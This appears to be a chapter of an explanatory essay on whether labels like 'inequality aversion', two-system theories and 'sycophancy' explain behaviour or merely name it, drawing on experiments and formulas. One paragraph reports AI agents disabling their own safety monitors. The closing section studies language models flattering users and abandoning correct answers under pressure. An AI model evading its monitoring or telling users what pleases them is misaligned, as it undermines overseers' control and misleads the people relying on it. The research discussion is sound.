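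A separate group judged each category. In some experiments, participants also judged filler categories, such as high school teachers. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, later repeated the version without fillers on 1,032 people. The table gives the average estimates out of 100.

| Sketch and version | Likely category alone | Unlikely category alone | Both, with "and" | Both, with "and are" |
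|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linda, one filler | 58 | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| Linda, no fillers | 48 | 21 | 30 | 22 |
| Linda, five fillers | 48 | 14 | 26 | 23 |
| Linda, no fillers, 2021 | 58 | 10 | 19 | 20 |
| James, one filler | 41 | 29 | 33 | 32 |
| James, no fillers | 45 | 20 | 43 | 20 |
| James, five fillers | 47 | 13 | 23 | 21 |
| James, no fillers, 2021 | 36 | 18 | 15 | 16 |

With one filler, Kahneman's prediction held for the Linda problem, but the James problem showed no effect with either wording. Hertwig then proposed removing the fillers, and, as he had predicted, the effect disappeared with "and are" but not with "and". Kahneman proposed adding five fillers and having people rank the categories first, and the effect returned with both wordings.

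Nobody had expected the fillers to matter so much, and Kahneman called the result without them "a complete surprise". He suggested that people who judge only one category read it carefully enough to notice what "and are" implies, while people who judge several compare Linda with the typical member of each. Hertwig pointed out that the five fillers had lowered the estimates for bank tellers without changing those for feminist bank tellers, so an experimenter could apparently make the effect appear or disappear by choosing the fillers. He conceded that the ambiguity of "and" was only one factor.

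The larger replication suggests that both men were explaining a result that may not be reliable. Chandrashekar and colleagues found that, without any fillers, people's estimates for feminist bank tellers were about twice those for bank tellers, and the effect was as large with "and are" as with "and". This counts against both the idea that the effect comes from an ambiguous "and" and Kahneman's suggestion that people think analytically when they have only one category to judge. One could defend his suggestion by saying that the online participants in 2021 read less carefully than the students had, but then it would fit either result.

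James is harder for representativeness to explain. He resembles an artistic Republican more than an ordinary one, yet the replication found no effect. Mellers and colleagues suspected that in their version with one filler, the estimates for artists and for Republicans were too close together to produce one. The table fits this idea, since the effect with "and" appears in all six rows where the likely category leads the unlikely one by 25 points or more, and in neither of the rows where the lead is 12 or 18. A large lead could be proposed as a condition for the effect, but it would need testing on new sketches because it comes from these same numbers.

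### Explaining a benefit by counting steps

For another kind of problem, Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage had explained in 1995 why frequencies help without calling anything transparent. Recall the group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Suppose that a sketch fits 80 percent of the engineers and 20 percent of the lawyers. To find the probability that a person who fits it is an engineer, someone who works with probabilities has to calculate

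(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2)

Someone who learns instead that the sketch fits 24 of the engineers and 14 of the lawyers only has to calculate 24 ÷ (24 + 14). Both methods give 63 percent, but the one with frequencies takes fewer steps. According to Gigerenzer, about three times as many answers follow Bayes' rule when a problem gives frequencies of this kind. If this explanation is right, relative frequencies, such as "80 percent of the engineers", won't help, because people still have to do all the multiplication.

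This explanation doesn't apply to the Linda problem, since the conjunction rule requires no arithmetic. But it shows what he thought was missing from "transparent". An experimenter can count the steps in a problem before anyone tries to solve it, but it is hard to know how transparent an answer is without seeing how many people get it right.

### Inequality aversion with numbers

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so a proposer who knows this should offer almost nothing. In experiments, many proposers offer half, and many responders reject small offers. Gigerenzer complains that researchers explain the equal divisions by saying that people have an "inequality aversion".

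The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had turned this phrase into a formula in 1999. For two players, it is

value to me = my money − a × (how far I am behind) − b × (how far I am ahead)

Here a measures how much a person minds having less than the other player, and b measures how much they mind having more. A player who is behind is ahead by 0, and a player who is ahead is behind by 0. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that b is no larger than a and is less than 1.

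Suppose the sum is 1 and the proposer offers a share s that is less than half. The proposer keeps 1 − s, so a responder who accepts will be 1 − 2s behind. Accepting is worth s − a(1 − 2s), and rejecting is worth 0. The responder therefore rejects the offer if

s < a(1 − 2s), which means that s < a ÷ (1 + 2a)

With a = 1, the responder rejects any offer below one third. With a = 0.5 the limit is a quarter, and with a = 4 it is four ninths. However large a is, the limit stays below one half, so according to the formula nobody rejects an equal division.

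To the proposer, keeping 1 − s is worth (1 − s) − b(1 − 2s), which equals (1 − b) − s(1 − 2b). If b is less than 0.5, every extra penny offered makes the proposer worse off, so they will offer only what they think the responder will insist on. A completely selfish proposer who knows that the responder has a = 1 will offer a third. Only a proposer with b above 0.5 prefers an equal division for its own sake. The equal divisions that Gigerenzer mentions may therefore come partly from fear of rejection, a possibility that the phrase "inequality aversion" conceals.

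The formula can also be wrong. It uses only the final amounts, so it predicts that people will reject the same offers whether another player or a machine chose them. Sally Blount found in 1995 that people accept smaller offers when a random device sets the division. Apparently responders also care whether someone meant to treat them badly.

But a formula can be as circular as a phrase. If a person rejects every offer below a third and accepts the rest, a researcher can calculate that a = 1. Saying that the person rejected those offers because their a is 1 only restates the rejections as a number. The number becomes informative only when the researcher uses it to predict what the same person will do in another game.

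### One person in several games

In *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* (2011), Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann had the same people play several games. They calculated a from the offers each person would reject in an ultimatum game, and b from a game in which one player alone decides how to divide the money. They used these values to predict behavior in two other games, a prisoner's dilemma and a game about contributing to a common fund.

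For example, suppose someone is indifferent between getting 20 pounds while the other player gets nothing and both getting 12. The formula gives 20 − 20b = 12, so b is 0.4. Now this person plays a prisoner's dilemma in which the other player has already cooperated. If they cooperate too, both get 14 pounds. If they don't, they get 17 and the other player gets 7. Taking advantage of the other player is worth 17 − 0.4 × 10, or 13, which is less than 14, so they should cooperate. Anyone whose b is below 0.3 should not cooperate.

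Blanco, Engelmann and Normann found that the model had some success in predicting the behaviour of the group as a whole but did less well with individuals. This can happen when a model correctly predicts how many people will cooperate but not which ones. Suppose the model predicts that the 40 people out of 100 with a b above 0.3 will cooperate. If 40 people do cooperate, its prediction for the group would be exactly right. But if b had nothing to do with cooperation, we would expect only 16 of those 40 cooperators to have a high b.

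Some of the failures may be due to careless or inconsistent choices, since a value calculated from a few decisions in one game will be imprecise. People may also want different things in different games, for example to return a favor in the prisoner's dilemma and to punish an insult in the ultimatum game. In that case "inequality aversion" is a bit like the power of Shoemaker's key to open his door. It describes how a person behaves in one game, and we can't assume it describes how they will behave in another.

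Inequality aversion is a better theory than Gigerenzer's one-line summary suggests. Fehr and Schmidt's version rules out many possible results, and experiments have produced some of them. But as an explanation of why a particular person rejects a low offer, it is still not much better than saying that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue."

### Why a name feels like an explanation

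Experiments suggest that many of us would be as impressed by a label as Molière's doctors were. In *The explanatory effect of a label* (2017), Carly Giffin, Daniel Wilkenfeld and Tania Lombrozo gave participants explanations of a person's behavior that appealed to some tendency or condition. Some versions named the condition, and others were equivalent but left the name out. Participants found the explanations with a name more satisfying.

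A further experiment supported one reason for this. When a condition has a name, people infer that all its cases share an underlying cause that is responsible for the behavior. This is close to Lewis's point about opium, and the inference is often sensible, because doctors who name a patient's symptoms usually know something about other patients with the same condition. But when a psychologist coins a name for a pattern of answers, the name makes it seem as if someone has found a common cause, when there may be none.

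Babak Hemmatian and Steven Sloman reported a related effect in *Community appeal* (2018). People rated an explanation more highly when its label was in common use, even though the label added no information about what it was supposed to explain. They may assume that if a whole community uses a word, someone in it must understand what it refers to. This is reasonable for most technical words, but it means that a circular term can become more convincing just because more people use it.

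These findings support Gigerenzer's warning that restatements "both create a theoretical void and cover it up". He objected only when researchers who lacked an explanation appeared to have one, because this discourages others from looking. OpenAI avoided that mistake in October 2026, after two of its AI agents had disabled or weakened their own safety monitoring. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation and had not determined whether the agents had followed instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

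## Two-system lists and other dichotomies

Psychologists can also explain a behavior by assigning it to one side of a pair of opposites. Allen Newell, a psychologist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, objected to this decades before Gigerenzer did, at a symposium whose papers he otherwise admired. *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (Newell, 1973) lists 24 pairs that motivated experiments at the time, such as nature versus nurture, serial versus parallel processing, and conscious versus unconscious.

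### Twenty questions with nature

In the game of twenty questions, each yes-or-no answer can halve the remaining possibilities, so twenty answers can pick out one object from about a million. Newell thought psychologists were playing this game with nature, trying to settle one question, such as whether memory uses one code or several, and then going on to the next. The strategy looks safe because each experiment risks little and gives an answer, but in Newell's words "clarity is never achieved". Psychologists grew tired of the questions or turned to something else without really settling them.

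When people hear different items in each ear at the same time, they find it easier to report everything from one ear and then the other than to report the items in pairs. An early explanation was that switching between ears takes time. Eighteen years and several hundred papers later, *Science* published another explanation, that items fade from memory and the order of the report determines how long each one must be remembered. Newell was confident that this wouldn't settle the question either.

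One reason, he thought, was that people can do the same task by different methods. Suppose ten people each learn something all at once, one of them on the first trial, another on the second, and so on. Their average score will rise by ten percentage points per trial, as if each person had learned gradually. Researchers who ask whether language models are role-playing or have real motives could make the same mistake if they average over models that differ.

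Newell suggested three remedies. Psychologists could build models complete enough to perform a task, study every aspect of one complex task such as chess, or write a single program that performs many small tasks. Each would require them to fit the results of different experiments together. A verdict such as "parallel" doesn't require this, because it leaves out most of what the experiment found.

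### Making a two-system list

In his essay for the Association for Psychological Science, Gigerenzer wrote that parts of psychology were stuck in the same way more than thirty years later, except that researchers now collected the dichotomies into lists. They put fast, unconscious and associative thinking under System 1, and slow, conscious and rule-based thinking under System 2. They could assign almost any behavior to one of the two systems after observing it, without a model of either.

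The lists began as an attempt to organize the field. In 1999 the psychologist Keith Stanovich put about a dozen theories in a table, and by 2004 he had 23. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, admit that such groupings caused problems because readers assumed that all the features on one side always occur together. *Dual Process Theory* combines the lists into more than twenty features for each kind of thinking, with the slow kind described as logical, uniquely human and egalitarian, among other things.

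Gigerenzer pointed out in 2024 that people once used much the same list to contrast women with men. They thought women were intuitive, fast and illogical, and needed guidance from men, who were slow, reflective and logical. He doesn't think the resemblance is intentional, and it doesn't show that the newer list is wrong. But if the same adjectives can describe two sexes or two mental systems, we can't learn much from them about how either system works.

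### Association versus rule

Gigerenzer and Regier (1996), in *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?*, looked closely at one pair. The psychologist Steven Sloman had proposed that people reason with two systems, one associative and one based on rules. Gigerenzer and Regier found too much slack in this distinction. Psychologists had linked it to at least five others, which Gigerenzer lists in his essay:

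| Theorist | Linked to association | Linked to rules |
|---|---|---|
| Smolensky | Intuitive processor | Conscious rule interpreter |
| Hinton | Intuitive processing | Rational processing |
| Schneider and Shiffrin | Automatic processing | Controlled processing |
| Evans | Matching based on perception | Process based on language and logic |
| Freud | Primary process | Secondary process |

These distinctions divide cases differently. For Schneider and Shiffrin, processing is automatic if a person has learned it so well that the appropriate input triggers it. A fluent reader's grasp of a simple sentence is automatic in this sense but also depends on language, so it belongs on the left in their row and on the right in Evans's. The positions are reversed for a medical student slowly comparing an X-ray with a reference picture, because matching pictures is perceptual but takes controlled attention.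 Gigerenzer and Regier recommended that Sloman sharpen his distinction by referring to explicit models of each process.

Güss and Powell (2026), in *Old Wine in a New Bottle*, concluded the opposite, that the terms all mean much the same. They collected nine pairs of terms, from Kant to Kahneman, and used a language model to turn a short definition of each term into a list of numbers. They used these lists to measure how similar the definitions were on a scale from −1 to 1. The average similarity was 0.87 among the terms for fast thinking and 0.83 among those for slow thinking.

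The definitions, however, were paraphrases. According to one original text, experienced people can size up a situation and judge it as familiar. In the paraphrase this becomes a "fast, intuitive process", so it isn't surprising that the analysis found it very similar to "intuitive". Güss and Powell also didn't compare the fast terms with the slow ones, so we can't tell whether opposites would have scored much lower. Even Kant's distinction between knowledge from experience and knowledge from reason alone, which isn't about speed or effort, scored at least 0.73 with every other pair. Their analysis shows that different psychologists use similar words for each kind of thinking, but two theories can share many words and still classify the fluent reader differently.

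### Counting the combinations

A list is testable only if it predicts that its features occur together. Suppose it has five pairs: fast or slow, unconscious or conscious, associative or rule-based, automatic or controlled, and effortless or effortful. A process could combine these in 2⁵, or 32, ways, but a strict two-system theory permits only two of them. Arie Kruglanski and Gigerenzer made this argument in 2011 with six pairs, which allow 64 combinations.

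A single clear exception would refute the strict theory. Evans and Stanovich call that theory a straw man, because they know of no theorist who requires all the features to occur together, and they doubt any psychological theory could meet such a standard. We can also work out what a looser theory would predict. Suppose half of all processes are of each type, and each of the five features independently matches its type 90 percent of the time. Then 0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵, or 59 percent, of processes have one of the two combinations the strict theory permits, and any two features agree in 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 percent, of processes.

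| Each feature matches its type | Processes in the two permitted combinations | Any two features agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 59% | 82% |
| 70% | 17% | 58% |
| 50% (no connection) | 6% | 50% |

To find out which row is closest to the truth, researchers would have to choose a fair sample of mental processes and measure each feature separately. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) considered whether a process is intentional, controllable, conscious and efficient, and argued that nobody had shown these four features to be correlated. They also argued that the features are probably unrelated and that psychologists should abandon the two types. Their first claim is a good reason to doubt the list, but a lack of evidence for a correlation doesn't show that the features are unrelated.

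The strict theory has many exceptions. Gigerenzer notes that doctors, managers and burglars often use heuristics deliberately. Shea and Frith (2016), in *Dual-process theories and consciousness*, distinguish whether a mental representation is conscious from whether the process that uses it is automatic. For example, a driver may be conscious of a red light and brake automatically. According to *Attentional sensitization of unconscious visual processing*, it is hard to find any process that meets all the classical criteria for automaticity, because attention and task demands often affect processes that are supposed to be independent of them. These cases rule out the top row of the table, but we would expect many of them even if the second row were true.

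In his 2024 article, Gigerenzer also argues that if intuition and reasoning are opposites, as the lists imply, people who score high on one should score low on the other. A meta-analysis of 75 studies found that the scores were unrelated. This test is weaker than it looks, because two processes could compete within one person even if some people are good at both. Similarly, a car's brake works against its accelerator, but drivers who brake hard don't necessarily accelerate gently.

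### One process with different rules

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer proposed that intuition and deliberation both follow rules, and that the task and a person's memory determine which rule applies. This is appealing because if we know which rule someone used, we can predict their answer without knowing whether they reached it by intuition or deliberation. For example, someone using the recognition heuristic to judge which of two cities is larger will choose the one they have heard of, whether they do so intuitively or reason that a city they have never heard of is probably small.

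Evans and Stanovich replied that any process a computer can simulate follows rules in some sense, so showing that both kinds of thinking follow rules doesn't show that one mechanism produces both. They are right, and "rule" in such a broad sense is itself close to a one-word label.

*Attention, memory and consciousness* describes a more specific alternative to a second kind of process, which is that cues may reach the same process at different times. People may notice a pistol before the face of the person holding it, so a quick response depends on the pistol alone and a slower one on both. An experimenter could test this by making the face easier to notice than the pistol.

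Evans and David Over argued in 2009 that simple heuristics make sense only within a dual-process framework. They objected that Gigerenzer's group wrote as if heuristics never led to errors, when a heuristic gives up accuracy to gain speed. In *We favor formal models of heuristics rather than lists of loose dichotomies*, Marewski, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2010) answered that their models predict how many errors to expect, as the recognition heuristic does for the quiz about cities.

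Heuristics also aren't always less accurate than more complex methods. Across 20 prediction problems, a heuristic called take-the-best, which uses only the best clue that separates the options, was right 71 percent of the time. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues, was right 68 percent. In another study, managers classed customers as inactive if they hadn't bought anything for nine months (six at one company). At three companies, this simple rule was right for 83, 77 and 77 percent of customers, compared with 75, 77 and 74 percent for a standard optimization model.

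These results refute the claim that heuristics always trade accuracy for speed, but they don't show when a manager will stop and question the rule, which dual-process theories try to explain. Marewski and colleagues wanted to replace the two types with precise models, but a model of the nine-month rule doesn't explain what makes someone abandon it.

### A shorter list

Evans and Stanovich accept much of the criticism. They agree, for example, that belief bias by itself shows only that two things influence people's answers. They therefore define the types by working memory, the limited capacity for holding information in mind and using it. Type 1 processes run by themselves once something triggers them and need little working memory. Type 2 processes need it to keep what a person is supposing separate from what that person believes. Speed, consciousness and the other features may go along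 with this difference but don't define it.

They also gave up the term "System 1", since Type 1 includes emotional reactions, innate mechanisms and well-practiced skills that may have little else in common. If a psychologist calls a response Type 1, we learn mainly that it didn't need much working memory. We still need something like representativeness to predict that people will choose the feminist bank teller.

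In a 2018 letter responding to Melnikoff and Bargh, Gordon Pennycook, Wim De Neys, Evans, Stanovich and a fifth colleague argued that dual-process theory could rest on a single dichotomy and didn't require any of the features to go together. Melnikoff and Bargh replied in *The Insidious Number Two* (2018) that a defining feature with no correlates can't predict anything. They also quoted recent work in which several of the five still described Type 1 processes as fast, autonomous and undemanding, as if these features did go together.

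Melnikoff and Bargh were right about the letter, but Evans and Stanovich's 2013 article does make predictions. If people need working memory to avoid the conjunction fallacy in the Linda problem, they should commit it more often while they have to remember something else. De Neys found that people gave far fewer correct answers under this memory load, and that those who committed the fallacy answered faster than those who didn't. In the four-card puzzle, time pressure and memory load also make people choose the cards named in the rule more often. If the load only made people guess, this bias should have weakened.

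It would be circular to call an answer Type 2 because a memory load disrupts it and then count the disruption as a prediction. Further experiments can test whether the same answers also take more time and come more often from people with greater cognitive ability. Evans and Stanovich say that this happens only under certain conditions. More able people suppress belief bias only when told to reason logically, and ability makes little difference in the four-card puzzle when certain realistic content points to the right cards. These predictions are useful, but they come from the correlations that the 2018 letter treated as optional.

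A single-process theorist could still say that harder rules need more working memory. Evans and Stanovich object that people can usually explain how they reached a correct answer but never give a bias as their reason for a wrong one. This suggests that people are unaware of the bias, but Evans and Stanovich no longer define the two types by awareness. They also cite brain-imaging studies in which different regions were active when people followed logic and when they followed belief. But Güss and Powell describe a 2015 study in which the same network was active whether people judged facial expressions intuitively or deliberately. There is good evidence that some answers need more working memory than others, but it doesn't settle whether the answers come from two kinds of process.

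### When people stop to think

In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2022) criticized two assumptions behind many dual-process theories. The first is that intuition cannot produce some answers. He reviewed research on reasoning, cooperation and moral judgment and found no solid support for this. The second concerns how people decide to switch from intuition to deliberation. If only deliberation can produce the right answer, a person who has just had a wrong intuition has nothing to compare it with, so they would have to deliberate to find out that they need to.

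De Neys proposes instead that intuition can produce several answers at once, including the correct one, and that people deliberate when competing answers are about equally strong. Suppose someone stops to think whenever the strengths of two answers differ by less than 0.3, and a tempting wrong answer has a strength of 0.6. For a beginner, the right answer might have a strength of only 0.2, so they quickly give the wrong one. With practice it rises to 0.6, and they stop to think. For an expert it reaches 0.95, and they quickly give the right answer. Practice should therefore make people slower before it makes them faster, a prediction that doesn't follow from a list that puts correct answers under slow thinking.

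The model also explains why people in *Biased but in Doubt* were less confident when a description and the group sizes suggested different answers. And it fits Evans and Stanovich's report that people who feel sure of their first answer spend less time rethinking it, even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

As with accessibility, researchers would have to measure the strength of each intuition before looking at how long people deliberate, and keep the same threshold across tasks. If they do, most of the explanation will come from the strengths and the threshold. Marewski and colleagues quote the psychologist Douglas Hintzman, who wrote in 1990 that once someone has spelled out a model, it hardly matters whether we call its parts systems, modules or processes.

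## Whether sycophancy explains model behavior or names it

AI researchers used the word "sycophancy" for several years before anyone could describe the steps that produce the behavior. Roughly, a model is sycophantic if it favors the user or the user's views when an accurate or candid response would not. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and described the update as "overly flattering or agreeable". Whether the word explains anything depends on which of three things people mean by it.

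### A pattern, a disposition and a product of training

Most researchers use "sycophancy" for a pattern in what models write. For example, a user says that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model agrees, although it answers 6 when nobody suggests a different answer. In this sense, sycophancy is the behavior to be explained. An ordinary sycophant flatters powerful people for personal gain, but Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues note in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (2026) that AI researchers have mostly dropped the motive from the word's meaning, because they usually can't observe one.

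People also say that a model agreed with a user *because* it is sycophantic, which treats the pattern as a disposition. If the only evidence for the disposition is that the model agrees with users, the explanation is as circular as saying that opium causes sleep because it has a dormitive virtue. As Lewis pointed out about opium, such an explanation can still rule out others, and the obvious alternative here is that the model didn't know the right answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong et al., 2025) counts agreement as sycophantic only if the model reliably gives the right answer when the user expresses no opinion. With this check, calling the agreement sycophantic at least rules out ignorance as its cause.

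The check does not rule out other explanations. The model may treat the user's claim as evidence, which is often sensible. It may also favor an answer because the answer appears in the text. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested the second explanation by putting the sentence "One of the listed options is B" before multiple-choice questions. The sentence doesn't endorse B, but it produced between half and all of the shift toward B that came from telling the models a professor had said the answer was B. A good part of the apparent deference therefore comes from mentioning the letter.

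In the third use, sycophancy is the result of training on human approval. During preference training, a stage of post-training, people compare pairs of responses and the developer trains the model to write the kind they prefer. If people prefer to hear that they are right, the model will learn to tell them so. This explanation isn't circular, because researchers could find evidence against it by checking which responses people prefer or at what stage of training a model starts to agree too much.

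### Which behaviors count

Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy and sorted the behaviors by whether the model favors the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or indirectly. The table shows how many papers dealt with each kind, though some dealt with several.

| What the model favors | Openly | Indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that can be checked | 44 | 11 |
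| An opinion or value | 30 | 16 |
| The user's abilities or character | 12 | 1 |
| The user's feelings | 11 | 5 |

They also asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviors from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The experts disagreed about what sycophancy is, though 94.3 percent of them agreed that it is a significant problem in current AI systems. Only about 18 percent of the variation in individual ratings came from differences between the behaviors. The rest came from differences between the experts and from noise.

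The average ratings were nevertheless very reliable, at 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is mostly because there were so many experts. If one rating has a reliability of r, the average of k ratings has a reliability of

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.184 and k = 106, this is 0.96. A large enough panel can therefore produce a stable ranking even if its members agree very little. Some of the disagreement may come from experts using the scale differently, since one who rates everything high will seem to disagree with one who doesn't.

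The experts gave their highest rating to a model that drops a correct answer when the user objects. They also gave unwarranted praise a high rating, 1.74, but gave a deferential tone only 0.21. For behaviors that concern the user's position, the ratings were almost the same whether or not the model was open about what it was doing.

The 94.3 percent of experts who agree that sycophancy is a problem may have different problems in mind. The word "availability" was ambiguous in a similar way. It could mean how easily examples come to mind or how many do, and the two meanings predicted different judgments. We should therefore check whether different measures of sycophancy give different results for the same models.

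### Gemini at both ends

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) challenged models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. Gemini changed its answers most often, in 62.47 percent of cases, and ChatGPT least often, in 56.71 percent. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mainly on requests for personal advice, and found that Gemini was the least sycophantic and GPT-4o had high rates of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues, like Ye and colleagues, treat this reversal as a sign that the two benchmarks measure different behaviors.

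They probably do, but the reversal is weak evidence for it because the studies tested different versions of the models. *SycEval* used Gemini 1.5 Pro and the May 2024 GPT-4o, while *ELEPHANT* used Gemini 1.5 Flash and the November 2024 GPT-4o. The highest and lowest models in *SycEval* were also less than six percentage points apart. Later versions of Gemini may not behave like either 1.5 model. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), which measures how strongly models validate people who describe a conflict at home or at work, Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most sycophantic models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least. This test is more like *ELEPHANT* than *SycEval*, yet an earlier Gemini was the least sycophantic model in *ELEPHANT*.

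Definitions of sycophancy differ. *SycEval* classified models' behavior as sycophantic in 58.19 percent of cases. In 43.52 percent of all cases, the model changed a wrong answer to a right one, which Fanous and colleagues call "progressive sycophancy", and in only about 15 percent it changed a right answer to a wrong one. Ye and colleagues coded a change from wrong to right as the opposite of sycophancy, so their definition would exclude about three quarters of the cases that *SycEval* counted as sycophantic.

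Cheng and colleagues instead define sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image that people try to keep up in front of others. To measure it, they compared how models and people responded to open-ended requests for advice. Models validated the user in 72 percent of their responses, and people did so in 22 percent. Models avoided giving direct guidance in 84 percent, and people did so in 21 percent.

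A model that sides with someone most people would blame may just have unusual moral views. To rule this out, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 conflicts from an online forum and had each one retold from the other side. In 48 percent of the conflicts, on average, the models told both parties that they weren't in the wrong. No consistent moral view would produce this, so the test measures something more specific than disagreement with the forum.

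A better comparison tests the same models on several benchmarks. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) does this with three small models whose developers have released copies from every stage of training. A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then usually train it on example requests with suitable responses, and after that on preferences. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic responses at each stage. "Dropped answers" are right answers the model gave up when challenged. "Opinions" is how often the model sided with a user's stated opinion when given two options, so 50 percent would be neutral. "Face" is an average of several measures from *ELEPHANT*.

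| Measure | Model | Base | After examples | After preferences | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Dropped answers | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Dropped answers | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
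| Face | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Face | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Face | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Between their base and final versions, all three models became less likely to drop a right answer but more likely to agree with opinions and preserve face. The base model figures are less certain because base models often write incoherent responses. Still, these results are better evidence than the Gemini rankings that the measures track more than one quantity, because the models and their training were the same in each case. If we were told only that post-training makes models more sycophantic, we couldn't predict whether the top three rows would rise or fall.

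### What training on approval predicts

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human approval should make a model agree more with false claims. In this kind of training, a reward model learns from people's comparisons to score responses. The developer then adjusts the language model to get higher scores, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behavior. In the simplest case, every response that agrees with the user's false claim gets one score and every response that corrects it gets another. Then

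odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × (score for agreeing − score for correcting))

where β is how hard the developer pushes for high scores.

If the last factor is 3, training triples the odds that the model agrees with a false claim. A model that agreed 20 percent of the time (odds of 1 to 4) would then agree 43 percent of the time (3 to 4), while one that agreed 1 percent of the time would rise only to 3 percent. If the reward model instead favors corrections by the same amount, the factor is 1/3 and the 20 percent falls to 8 percent. Training on approval should therefore increase sycophancy only where the reward model favors agreement, and should make little difference where the model was already sure.

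Real scores vary among responses of the same kind, and under strong pressure a few agreeing responses with very high scores can reverse the result. But researchers can measure the scores before training. When Shapira and colleagues did this for several models and datasets, the gap in scores predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall.

The formula multiplies existing odds, so it explains how approval could amplify sycophancy but not how sycophancy begins. Yang and colleagues' figures don't support the claim that preference training is the primary cause of sycophancy, although 88.7 percent of the experts in Ye and colleagues' survey agreed with it. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine rows of the table, by an average of 4.2 points. In OLMo 3, the largest increase in agreement with opinions came after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers a program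 can check.

Human approval may still have an indirect effect. Developers often have stronger models write the example responses, and those models have gone through preference training. The small models could therefore have learned a tendency to agree from these examples. Yang and colleagues couldn't test this because the stronger models' developers don't publish their training methods.

The kinds of behavior that increase offer slight evidence of such an effect. Cheng and colleagues compared the responses that people preferred in several datasets with the ones they rejected. For advice, the preferred responses were more often validating (38 percent against 33) and indirect (58 against 54), but no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. In Yang and colleagues' models, validation and indirectness rose sharply when the developers trained the models on examples, while acceptance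 of the user's framing was already high in the base models. The behaviors that increased were therefore the ones people preferred, but they increased at an earlier stage than the approval account would suggest.

### How firmly a model holds its answer

Yao and colleagues found one reason why researchers disagree about where sycophancy comes from. Whether a model changes its answer depends on how far a suggestion moves it and how firmly it already held the answer. Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 60 percent and a certain wrong one 20 percent, a lead of 3 to 1. If the user's claim multiplies the odds in favor of the wrong answer by 5, the wrong answer leads by 5 to 3 and the model switches to it. If post-training changes the probabilities to 90 and 2 percent, a lead of 45 to 1, the same claim reduces the lead to 9 to 1 and the model keeps its answer. The post-trained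 model looks less sycophantic even though it gives the user's claim the same weight.

Post-training made answers much firmer in the 13 versions of open models that Yao and colleagues tested. This may be why Yang and colleagues' models abandoned fewer correct answers after post-training, even though they agreed with opinions more often. On matters of opinion, a model may have no firm answer to begin with.

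Yao and colleagues grouped questions by how firmly each model held its answer, so that they could compare models fairly. They found two behaviors that arise at different stages of training. When a claim comes before the question, even base models give it weight, and they give a professor's claim more weight than an unreliable stranger's. Post-training mostly preserves this ranking of sources. But when a model answers correctly and the user replies "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely keep their answer, while post-trained models often drop it. The released models dropped the answers they held least firmly more than half the time.

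This second behavior is already present after training on examples. In the Tülu 3 family, the model gives way most at that stage and less after preference training, while OLMo 2 gives way more with every stage. So neither behavior starts with preference training, though it can strengthen one of them in some models.

When the user's reply names another answer ("I think the answer is B"), being certain often no longer keeps a model from giving up its original answer. OLMo 2 gave up all of the answers it was most certain of. The released Qwen2.5 model gave up only about a quarter of its most certain answers and nearly all of its least certain ones, as we would expect if it were weighing the user's claim against its own information. A single sycophancy rate would hide this difference.

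The two teams' seemingly conflicting results for base models are compatible if base models yield more to alternative answers than to objections. In Yang and colleagues' test, base models dropped 59 to 78 percent of their right answers, with Llama 3.1, the base model for Tülu 3, at 59 percent. The challenges in that test argue for another answer, sometimes with reasons or a citation, while "Are you sure?" offers no alternative or reasons. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 dropped about half of its answers when the user named an alternative, and few when the user only objected.

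### One mechanism or several

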